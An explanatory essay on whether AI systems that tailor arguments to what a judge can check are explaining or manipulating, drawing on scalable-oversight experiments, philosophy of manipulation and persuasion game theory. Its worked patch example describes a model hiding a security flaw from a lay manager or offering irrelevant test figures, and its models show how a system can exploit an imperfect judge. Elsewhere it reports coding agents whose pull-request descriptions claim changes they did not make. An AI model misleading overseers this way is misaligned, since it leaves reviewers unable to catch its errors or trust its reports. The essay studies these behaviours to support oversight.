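# When AI Systems Tailor Arguments to an Evaluator's Expertise, Is It Communication or Manipulation?

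## What it means for an AI system to tailor an argument to its judge

Tailoring means that an AI system changes an answer or argument based on information or guesses about the person it is addressing. Teachers and doctors do this routinely, and a system that couldn't would explain things poorly. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) proposes explanation software that starts from an "audience model", a record of who the audience is and what they already know, which the software updates during the exchange.

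Tailoring an argument is harder to assess when the reader is also the judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept the system's answer. A system that learns what a judge knows can use that information to explain its answer better, but it can also use it to identify arguments the judge cannot check.

### What judges do

Developers ask judges to grade a model's answers to find out how good the model is. Human grading has long been the gold standard, but it is expensive in fields that need specialists. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labels at up to $500 an hour. Other models now do much of the grading, and *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) treats the practice as established.

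Judges have more influence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to score well with that second model, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people comparing answers cannot tell true ones from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

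Anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer is also a judge, and often a poorly equipped one. Language models increasingly give users arguments that the users could not have produced, such as multistep derivations and audits of long schedules. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from the observation that reading such an argument does not by itself tell the user whether to accept its conclusion.

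Researchers have named some of the ways an AI system can win approval without being correct. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms from earlier work, including matching a user's views, deferring to a user's factual claims and repeating a user's mistakes. Many researchers blame RLHF, but in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training and found that the models had reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores before preference training began. Judge hacking is a broader term for winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right.

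A sycophantic model tailors its argument to what the judge would like to hear. A model can also tailor its argument to what the judge can check, without flattering the judge or agreeing with anything the judge has said.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. The most important experiment would test human judges with systems far more capable than they are. Nobody can run it yet, so researchers often use a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system and researchers grade the pair against an expert's answers.

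One much-tested proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The proposal rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the system. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, since a real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time. Experimenters usually measure judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that most people outside the laboratory are in a situation closer to consultancy than to debate, because one model gives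 them one answer and they decide whether to accept it.

### Three gaps between system and judge

A judge can be at a disadvantage because of a lack of information, a lack of expertise, or different beliefs and values. Experimenters have not always distinguished between these causes.

An information gap exists when the system has read something that the judge has not. Michael and colleagues created one in their experiment by having judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they had never seen, while the debaters had the full text and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. Because the stories were fiction, the judges' general knowledge was almost no help. Michael and colleagues say this arrangement creates an "expertise gap", but they also note that the debaters could close it by quoting until they had revealed the whole story. This is one reason the researchers slightly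 penalized judges for each extra round.

Showing the judge all the material does not close an expertise gap, because the judge can read every line and still not know what it means. Here, a lay judge is one who cannot check the substance of an argument in the field concerned, and an expert judge is one who can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) took a step toward studying this gap. Some of its tasks hid an article from the judge. Others, in fields including mathematics, coding and logic, hid nothing and left only a difference in skill. However, the judges were language models, mostly weaker than the models they judged, and a model that is weaker across the board is not quite the same as a capable adult who never trained in one particular field. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used a similar arrangement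 for code and logic puzzles, with weaker models as judges and the full problem visible to them.

*nyu code debates update postmortem* describes an experiment by the NYU Alignment Research Group that came closer to the real case. Judges who could not program had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could see the code, question the models and use a search engine. The group dropped the project after two small pilots with five judges, mainly because the debaters, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, argued too badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones. The pilots therefore settled little about lay judges.

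A judge's beliefs and values are different from the training needed to check a claim. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Their paper opens with the problem of AI systems that know more than their evaluators, but the two groups they compared differed in their beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied values. They showed each model a description of a judge whose values clashed with the model's own earlier answers, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, and asked which side the model would like to argue. The questions had no agreed right answer, so the study did not measure judges' accuracy.

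Some experiments mix a gap in information with a gap in expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, recruited non-experts, and sorted the participants by whether they started with a true or a false general belief. One of the false beliefs was that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes this is missing a fact that a quick search would supply (the experimenters told participants not to search), and it is debatable whether that counts as a lack of expertise. The experimenters concede that every current stand-in for the gap between people and more capable systems is imperfect, including their own.

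Researchers have decent practical reasons for hiding a story from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise, and that a judge who has not read the text makes a workable non-expert. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their "non-experts" lacked the necessary information but were otherwise as capable as the "experts". They offered this setup as an analogy for people overseeing systems that know more than they do.

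Hiding a text from a judge is only a loose analogy for a judge's lack of training, and the difference matters for tailoring. A judge who lacks only the text can usually see what a quotation proves once it is supplied, but an untrained judge may not, however much material the system provides. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped judges when an article was hidden but gave mixed results when nothing was, which is some direct reason to doubt that such results carry over. Experiments with hidden stories, or with judges sorted by opinion, are therefore fairly weak evidence about a system that picks its arguments for someone who cannot follow them.

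### One patch, two judges

Suppose a model has written a patch, a small change to existing software, for a company's website, where the page customers use to upload photos keeps crashing. The patch stops the crashes, but the model has identified one weakness in it. The new code checks a file's name but not its contents, so an attacker could upload a harmful program disguised as a photo. The model still recommends approval because the company is losing orders when the page crashes. A project manager who has never written code and a security engineer who reviews code for a living must both agree.

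The model writes to the engineer that the upload code checks a file's extension but not its content, and names the function where this happens. It could write any of three versions for the manager.

Version A uses plain words and still mentions the weakness. In it, the model writes that the page no longer crashes but still accepts files based on their labels, so someone could sneak in a harmful program. The model recommends approving the patch anyway.

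Version B is just as plain and drops the weakness. The page no longer crashes and the patch deserves approval.

Version C consists of only two claims, that the patch passes all 1,412 automated tests and that those tests run 94% of the code. Even if both are true, they have no bearing on the weakness because none of the tests uploads a disguised file, and the manager has no way of knowing that.

The engineer would probably ask what the tests check. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. These answers are self-reported. Even so, version C offers the manager a kind of evidence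 that professionals say they rely on less for AI-written changes, in place of a check that the manager cannot carry out. The technical tone may also help persuade the manager, since Liu and colleagues include a weakness for jargon among the biases that a debater could exploit.

AI coding agents submit changes to real projects as pull requests, which someone has to approve before the changes take effect. The survey cites repository studies in which many of these requests got no human review. When a person does review one, the agent's own description is the main source of information. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of these requests and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7%. The most common problem was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made.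 These mismatches were rare, and they are not evidence of tailoring, because an inaccurate description can mislead every reader alike. But they do show that a manager who reads only the description is relying on an account that is sometimes wrong.

### What can change between audiences

Six things can differ between what the engineer reads and what the manager reads:

- Wording: "validates the file extension" becomes "trusts the label on a file".
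- Depth: the engineer gets the mechanism and its location in the code, the manager a sentence on what could go wrong.
- Choice of evidence: the model can cite test counts, describe how an attack would go, or point to a week without crashes.
- Caveats: the weakness can appear in full, shrink to "minor limitations", or vanish.
- Stated confidence: one reader learns that the patch is probably safe for now, the other that it is safe.
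- Verdict, meaning the final answer or recommendation apart from the words that support it: the engineer reads "approve once someone has fixed the file check" and the manager reads "approve".

When people ask a model to explain something to a child or to a specialist, they usually want it to adjust the wording and depth. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tests such requests for audiences ranging from "Child" to "Expert". Version A changes only wording and depth. Version B also removes a caveat, though every remaining sentence can be true. Version C uses more technical language than the manager would like, so it is in some ways the least adapted of the three, and a reader who expects tailoring to look like simplification would miss it. All three versions recommend approval, so comparing only their verdicts would show no difference.

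The same kind of change can help the judge or disable the judge, so the six items can't be sorted into permitted and forbidden ones. The manager may only ever read a short explanation, so the model has to leave out some depth to be understood at all. But if it keeps cutting, it will eventually cut the sentence about disguised files. Whether a cut counts as manipulation depends on what the manager could still have decided without the missing text.

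## What separates explaining from manipulating

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what belongs in the middle. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

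Most of these philosophers were thinking about people, so their accounts are worth checking against the three messages the model could send the project manager. Version A explains the file-check weakness in plain words, version B leaves it out, and version C gives only the test figures.

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

An influence that literally bypasses reason works without the target thinking at all, as in the popular (and probably exaggerated) picture of subliminal advertising. None of the three messages does that, since the manager reads and thinks about each one. Noggle points out that defining manipulation this strictly would also exclude guilt trips and peer pressure. A looser definition that covers any nonrational influence would include dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone considers manipulative.

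Other philosophers hold that manipulation damages a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. On Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits the patch example quite well. Version B leaves out a reason against approval, the risk of a disguised file. Version C gives a reason that has no bearing on that risk, and Version A does neither of these things.

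Noggle argued in 1996, in *Manipulative Actions*, that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it settles on something less relevant to the choice. Version B would count as manipulation if the model were trying to make the manager believe that the patch has no known weakness. Version C would count for the same reason, and also because it directs the manager's attention to the test figures. In Claudia Mills's narrower account, a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. This describes version C well but doesn't fit version B, which contains hardly any argument.

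None of the versions seems to use pressure. A standard example of pressure is a doctor who tells a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The model could similarly reproach the manager for asking questions, but it doesn't. If it mentioned that the company loses orders whenever the page crashes, it would only be giving a reason to approve the patch, since it did not cause the losses and is not threatening anyone with them.

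### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the decision. The weaknesses include cognitive biases, as well as particular people's fears, hopes and money troubles, which companies can infer from data. A system can detect and exploit an inability to read code in much the same way, even though that inability is not a bias or a fear.

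A manager who received version B and later tried to reconstruct the decision would remember a short message saying the crashes had stopped, with nothing to suggest that a sentence was missing. Version C fits the definition less easily, because the manager knows that the model recommended approval and that the test figures were persuasive. The only thing hidden is that the figures are irrelevant, which the manager lacks the training to see.

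It therefore matters what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from the user. In the patch example, the objective is approval, and the model states it openly in all three versions. Under a strict reading of this definition, version C is not manipulation, and version B probably isn't either.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, doubts that hiddenness is the right criterion. Home buyers may know why an estate agent baked cookies before a viewing, and people who struggle to cancel a subscription often know that the company made it difficult. Klenk counts both as manipulation. He also objects that the criterion leaves some of the work to victims, who are expected to get better at spotting tricks. This objection is especially strong for lay judges, because a project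 manager can't learn to recognize irrelevant test figures without learning a fair amount about testing.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of hidden influence is to a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a manipulator's target can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence. The patch example gives the reply some support, because the manager makes the decision in all three versions, although on a poor basis in two of them.

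### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include. It identifies problems with each and does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward in training. A model whose training rewards human approval probably has an incentive to get approval by any means available, but it has the same incentive when it writes version A. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They suggest that a possible sign of intent is the system adapting its behavior in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person.

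Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behavior. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, though they can't say how much a person must be unaware of. They also consider a definition of harm under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Uncomfortably, this definition implies that version B in the patch example harms no one if nobody ever uploads a disguised file, because the company gets its orders back.

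### What listeners assume

These accounts do not explain very well how version C misleads anyone with two true statements. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, gave the standard explanation in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). According to his cooperative principle, conversation works because listeners assume speakers are cooperating. They expect speakers to have evidence for their claims, give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Listeners use these assumptions to infer things the speaker never stated, which Grice called implicatures.

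A manager who reads that 1,412 tests passed will assume that the tests are relevant and conclude that the patch is safe. One who reads version B will assume that the model would have mentioned any weakness it knew of, and conclude that there isn't one. Both messages can be true and still lead the manager to a false conclusion. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone persuades a person not to fly by describing real recent crashes. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes while knowing that everyone will.

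Grice's principle also accounts for innocent tailoring. How much information a purpose requires depends on the listener, so an engineer and a manager can get answers of very different lengths that are both cooperative. The principle is less useful to a judge deciding whether to trust a system, because it assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and the judge needs to find out whether that is true.

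The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, a speaker tries to reach an understanding and makes claims that the listener can challenge and reject. In strategic action, a speaker tries to produce an effect on the listener, either openly, as in haggling, or covertly. Habermas classed manipulation as strategic action that is deliberately concealed. The manager can challenge Version A, and might answer that the site stores medical photos and can't take the risk, but a non-programmer couldn't sensibly dispute anything in Version C.

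Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, applied Habermas's theory to language models. They took posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their views, added the line "You have one chance to change my view", and collected replies from three models. They used classifiers to detect nine social signals in the replies, such as knowledge, trust and support. Nearly every model reply expressed trust in the poster, while trust was the second rarest signal in human comments that had changed a poster's mind. The odds that a model's reply conveyed knowledge were about 47% lower than for those human comments. Even so, when crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of replies, they picked GPT-3.5-turbo's as more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases.

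These models are now several generations old, and the crowdworkers were guessing at someone else's state of mind. More basically, the study is hard to use to separate explanation from manipulation because the classifiers detect only whether a speaker expresses trust, not whether the speaker does so to reach an understanding or to win. The added line asked the models to produce an effect, so their replies were arguably strategic in Habermas's sense from the start.

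### Four working tests

Klenk makes a similar point about text in general. The sentence "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. A single message is therefore not enough to tell explanation from manipulation. The accounts above suggest four questions to ask.

*Are the claims the same for both audiences?* This question tests for audience-invariance, which means that the verdict, factual claims, stated confidence and decisive caveats stay the same whoever is asking, though the wording may vary. A caveat is decisive if it could change the decision of a judge who understood it. Version A passes even though it omits the function's name, because the name would not affect the manager's decision. Versions B and C fail because they omit the weakness.

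*Could the system show each audience the other's version without losing approval?* Susser and colleagues observe that once people know about an influence, they can account for it in their decisions. A message that depends on hidden influence should therefore become less persuasive if its reader sees what other readers got. An engineer would find version A short on detail but would still learn about the weakness from it. A manager who had approved the patch after reading version B might well withdraw the approval once a colleague explained the engineer's version. The explanation matters because the manager might otherwise reject the engineer's version just because it was unreadable.

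One way to tell explaining from manipulating is to check whether the judge becomes more accurate. Tarsney proposes to call an AI system's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney chose conditions that researchers could roughly create by giving people that information and time. When experimenters already know the right answers, they can measure the judge's accuracy directly, though they need many cases.

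*Would the system have tailored its argument the same way if its answer had been wrong?* This test adapts an idea from *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), which defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, using means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. The paper suggests comparing the method a speaker chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. With a model, one can approximate this by changing the case so that its answer is wrong and seeing whether the argument changes too. The figures in version C would look just as good for a patch that let strangers delete the customer database, as long as no test tried it. Plain wording should not count against a model here, since an honest model would use plain words even when sincerely mistaken.

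| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claims | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Swapped versions | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably fails, since an engineer would ask what the tests check |
| Judge accuracy | Probably passes | Can pass if the model is usually right | Can pass if the model is usually right |
| Wrong answer | Passes if the model would also report a fatal flaw | One message cannot settle it | Probably fails |

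### Where the tests disagree

High accuracy on the judge-accuracy test may mean only that the model is usually right and the manager usually obeys. Suppose the manager has to decide on 100 patches and would get 60 right without help. The model gets 90 right and writes messages like version C that always persuade the manager. The manager's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so the messages pass. But the manager now repeats all ten of the model's mistakes, including any that an unaided manager would have caught. If the model were right only half the time, as in consultancy, the manager would be too.

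A model could also send everyone the engineer's version. This would pass the same-claims and swapped-versions tests, but the manager would learn nothing from it. A lie told to every reader can also pass both tests if nobody catches it. Consistency between audiences is evidence against one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't guarantee that readers understood the message or that it was true.

Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She could say the same things to everyone, show each group the other's leaflets and leave voters better informed. Klenk still considers this manipulative, because she would change tactics as soon as something else worked better. Many people would probably disagree, and a voter has little to complain about so far. For a judge who supervises an AI system, though,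 an attitude like the politician's is a serious warning that the system may use other tactics in the next case.

That is a reason to give the wrong-answer test the most weight in questions of oversight, since people need oversight most when a system is wrong. But the test is harder to run because someone has to know which answers are wrong, whereas the same-claims test needs only two messages and a careful reader.

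### Hard cases

#### Simplifications that are strictly false

Suppose version A said, "The page can no longer crash." This is strictly false, because the page would still crash on a file larger than two gigabytes, although the company's server rejects such files before they reach it. The engineer's version mentions this exception, so the two readers have received different claims. Yet the exception does not affect the manager's decision, and an engineer who read the simpler sentence would not be bothered by it.

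It seems right to apply the same-claims test only to claims that bear on the decision. But the model chooses which claims those are, and the manager can't check the choice. Tarsney gives a reason to be wary of this. If a system only had to leave people with well-supported beliefs, it could conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would correctly believe vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney rejects such a standard as paternalistic. A false simplification is easier to defend if the reader would not mind having missed the full story after learning it.

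#### Omissions forced by length

Every short message leaves something out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting information might be manipulative even when the information is accurate. Lack of space doesn't excuse version B if the model had room for another sentence. Version C has even less excuse, because it uses its space for test figures. A model with very little space should presumably start with whatever would most change the manager's decision, as in the eight-word message "It works, but ask security about uploads first."

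The manager could learn the rest by asking follow-up questions. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues (2021) that users ask a truthful system whether they would significantly change their minds after researching the topic for a day. This might help the manager a lot, but Tarsney replies that people often have no chance to ask or don't think to, and that a capable system might find an answer that misleads without being plainly false.

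#### A true conclusion reached through a bad argument

Suppose approving the patch is correct and version C persuades the manager. The manager ends up with a true belief and the company does well. On Renzo's account, this could still count as manipulation, because the manager did the right thing for the wrong reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception similarly, associating it with high levels of "process harm" because it circumvents a person's rational decision-making.

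Even a busy manager who cares only about results has reason to care why they approve a patch, because not every patch will be good. A manager who approves a good patch because of its test count will approve a bad one for the same reason. If developers use those approvals in training, they will also reward the model for the test count.

#### Systems without clear intentions

Susser and colleagues say manipulation must be intentional, and Mills says the manipulator must know that the reasons they offer are bad. Whether AI systems have intentions or knowledge in this sense is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. The algorithm could easily end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Philosophers could say that manipulation never needs intent,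 that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does so only in a looser sense. They could also blame the designers for not taking enough care.

AI researchers have often dropped the requirement of intent. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require a system to have beliefs or goals. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also leaves out intent, and concedes that its definition is broader than the ordinary one. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without this requirement, a system that misled someone once, by chance, while trying out behaviors in training would count as a manipulator.

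Park and colleagues' word "systematically" seems to resolve most of this worry, because a single accident is not a pattern. A judge can also apply all four tests without knowing whether the model intends anything. Intent may still help predict deception. Tarsney notes that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one without that intent.

### Doesn't all persuasion adapt to its audience?

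Someone could object that these tests treat an ordinary feature of speech as suspicious. Any report on the patch is tailored to some audience. The engineer's version suits engineers, and sending it to everybody would favor the people who can read it. Framing is unavoidable too. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate, its death rate, or both in some order, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate. Some systems are even designed to influence people. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of math exercises for students, which would be useless if they didn't change what students believe.

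There may be no boundary between explaining and manipulating. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Shlomo Cohen argues that there is no sharp line between manipulative and innocent influence, and that manipulation is not typically bad because so much of it helps people get along. If he is right, a rule against adapting arguments to judges would deprive lay people of explanations they can follow, to prevent something nobody can define.

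Most of this is true, but it doesn't justify versions B and C. Noggle answers the point about framing with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse one who uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a model has to choose some wording for the manager, but it doesn't have to leave out a weakness that the manager is unlikely to notice. Versions A and C are also still different, even if the boundary between explaining and manipulating is blurry.

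Tarsney adds that people can safely tolerate one-sided arguments from lawyers and advertisers because they expect them, and because human speakers and listeners have roughly similar abilities. A lay judge facing a capable model has less of that protection, which is a decent argument for holding the model to a stricter standard than a salesperson.

The reply works less well for framing. A survival rate and a death rate express the same fact, so a model that gives one to nervous patients and the other to calm ones could pass the same-claims test. But it might fail the swapped-versions test if the patients would have decided differently with the other figure. Giving everyone both figures would remove the difference between audiences, but the model would still have to put one first.

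## A model of a speaker who knows what the judge can check

The wrong-answer test is to ask how a speaker would argue if its answer were wrong. Economists have studied a similar question for decades using simplified games, in which a speaker knows something, wants a listener to act a certain way, and chooses what to say. The games leave out most of a real conversation, but economists can use them to work out exactly how the speaker's best strategy depends on what the listener can verify.

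### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will report only a range that contains the truth.

In a standard textbook version, a patch's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the speaker wants the judge to estimate it as 0.1 higher than it is, a bias of 0.1. If the judge believed exact figures, the speaker would inflate them, so exact figures aren't credible. But the speaker can credibly report whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The judge then estimates 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker whose patch is at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so speakers with worse patches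 prefer to send "low" and speakers with better ones prefer "high". Two ranges are the most the speaker can credibly distinguish with this bias, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the speaker can't convey anything.

Sobel and Crawford also found that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing useful. A system that seeks approval whether or not its patch is good can't reveal anything through cheap talk either, because it would say the same thing in both cases. If such a system tells the project manager that a patch is safe, and the manager can't check, the manager should decide as if it had said nothing.

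### One speaker, two audiences

The patch's author has to convince an engineer as well as a manager. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how a second listener affects a speaker's honesty. The game has two possible states of the world, and each listener has a best action in each state. The speaker's gain from honesty, for a given listener and state, is how much better off the speaker is if that listener acts on the truth instead of on a lie. Honest talk with one listener in private is possible if this gain is at least zero in both states. In public, both listeners hear the same message, so only the sum of the two gains has to be at least zero in each state.

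Suppose the system has no reason to lie about good patches. When a patch is bad, the system loses 1 point if the manager learns the truth and gains 2 if the engineer does, perhaps because the engineer would fix the patch. In private, only the engineer can trust the system. In public, telling the truth gains the system 1 point overall, so both can trust it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. But if the manager's approval is worth 3 points, telling the truth in public loses the system 1 point overall, so a public message is uninformative even to the engineer, who would have heard the truth in private. They call this subversion, and one of their examples is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

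Two incentives to lie can also cancel out when a speaker addresses both audiences at once. A firm wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low, so neither can trust what it says privately, but both may be able to trust what it announces publicly.

In this two-state game, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private can also be honest in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) extended the game to three types of speaker and found exceptions. Adding an audience seems to matter outside the theory too, since a laboratory experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) found that it changed communication with the first audience.

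These results give some support to the swapped-versions test. If the manager and the engineer both read the same message, the engineer's presence can protect the manager, but only if the system gives enough weight to the engineer's reaction and the manager understands the message.

### Facts that a speaker can hide but not fake

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, for example because of truth-in-advertising laws. Concealment fails if buyers can detect it. Suppose products score from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product scores 10 will reveal the score. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has a 9 at best, so a salesman with a 9 does better by revealing it, and the same reasoning applies down the scale. Buyers end up treating silence as a sign of the lowest score, and salesmen disclose everything.

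This reasoning protects the engineer much better than the manager. An engineer who reads version B, which leaves out the weakness, would expect a sentence on how the code handles disguised files and would take its absence as a warning. The manager wouldn't know anything was missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges takes verification to an extreme.

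Limited attention also weakens disclosure. In a second version of the game, the buyer can absorb only a few of the available facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one they heard. Version C might be an example, with the test count and the coverage figure as the two best facts about the patch. But the manager can't tell how good those facts are, so they can't infer much about the unreported ones.

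*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Where a message falls depends partly on who reads it. The engineer can open the function to verify the claim that the code ignores a file's contents, but for the manager the same claim is close to cheap talk.

### Persuading a judge who knows the rules

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the speaker more power by letting them commit in advance to a rule for producing evidence, which the listener knows. In its main example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a courtroom judge, who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Only 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone with no evidence and convict 30% with perfect evidence.

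The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. An implicated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Probability theory requires only that the judge's beliefs average to the original 30%. They do, because the judge is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and puts guilt at 50% in the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a speaker can't gain more from a rational listener in any other communication game, so the prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases.

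### A numerical illustration

The courtroom judge in that example can't check anything independently. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) adds a listener who sometimes catches lies. The illustration below simplifies their model and uses invented numbers.

An AI system produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and it knows which ones. It commits to a rule for which answers to defend. The judge knows the rule, rejects undefended answers, and approves a defended answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. The judge also catches a share *d* of the wrong answers that the system defends, and never mistakes a right one for a wrong one.

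The system wants as many approvals as possible, so it defends all 300 right answers. Let *x* be the share of the 700 wrong answers that it also defends. After the judge's check, 700*x*(1 − *d*) of these remain. The judge will approve the remaining answers only if at least half of them are right, which means that

700*x*(1 − *d*) ≤ 300, or *x* ≤ 3 / (7(1 − *d*)).

The system chooses the largest *x* this allows, up to 100%. That is 43% when *d* is 0, 86% when *d* is 0.5, and 100% when *d* is 4/7 (about 0.57).

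| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Wrong answers defended | Caught | Wrongly approved | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 70% |
| 4/7 | 700 | 400 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 560 | 140 | 86% |

Wrong approvals stay at 30% of all answers until *d* passes 4/7, because a stricter check makes the answers that survive it more credible, which lets the system defend more wrong answers before the judge stops approving. A somewhat better judge may therefore receive more bad arguments. Below the threshold, the judge is also no more accurate than if they rejected every answer unread.

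The number of errors a judge catches can therefore be misleading. Someone who trained this judge from *d* = 0 to *d* = 0.5 would see caught errors rise from 0 to 300 and might reasonably call the training a success. Wrong approvals would have fallen from 300 to 150 if the system had kept its old rule, but once it adjusts, they return to 300.

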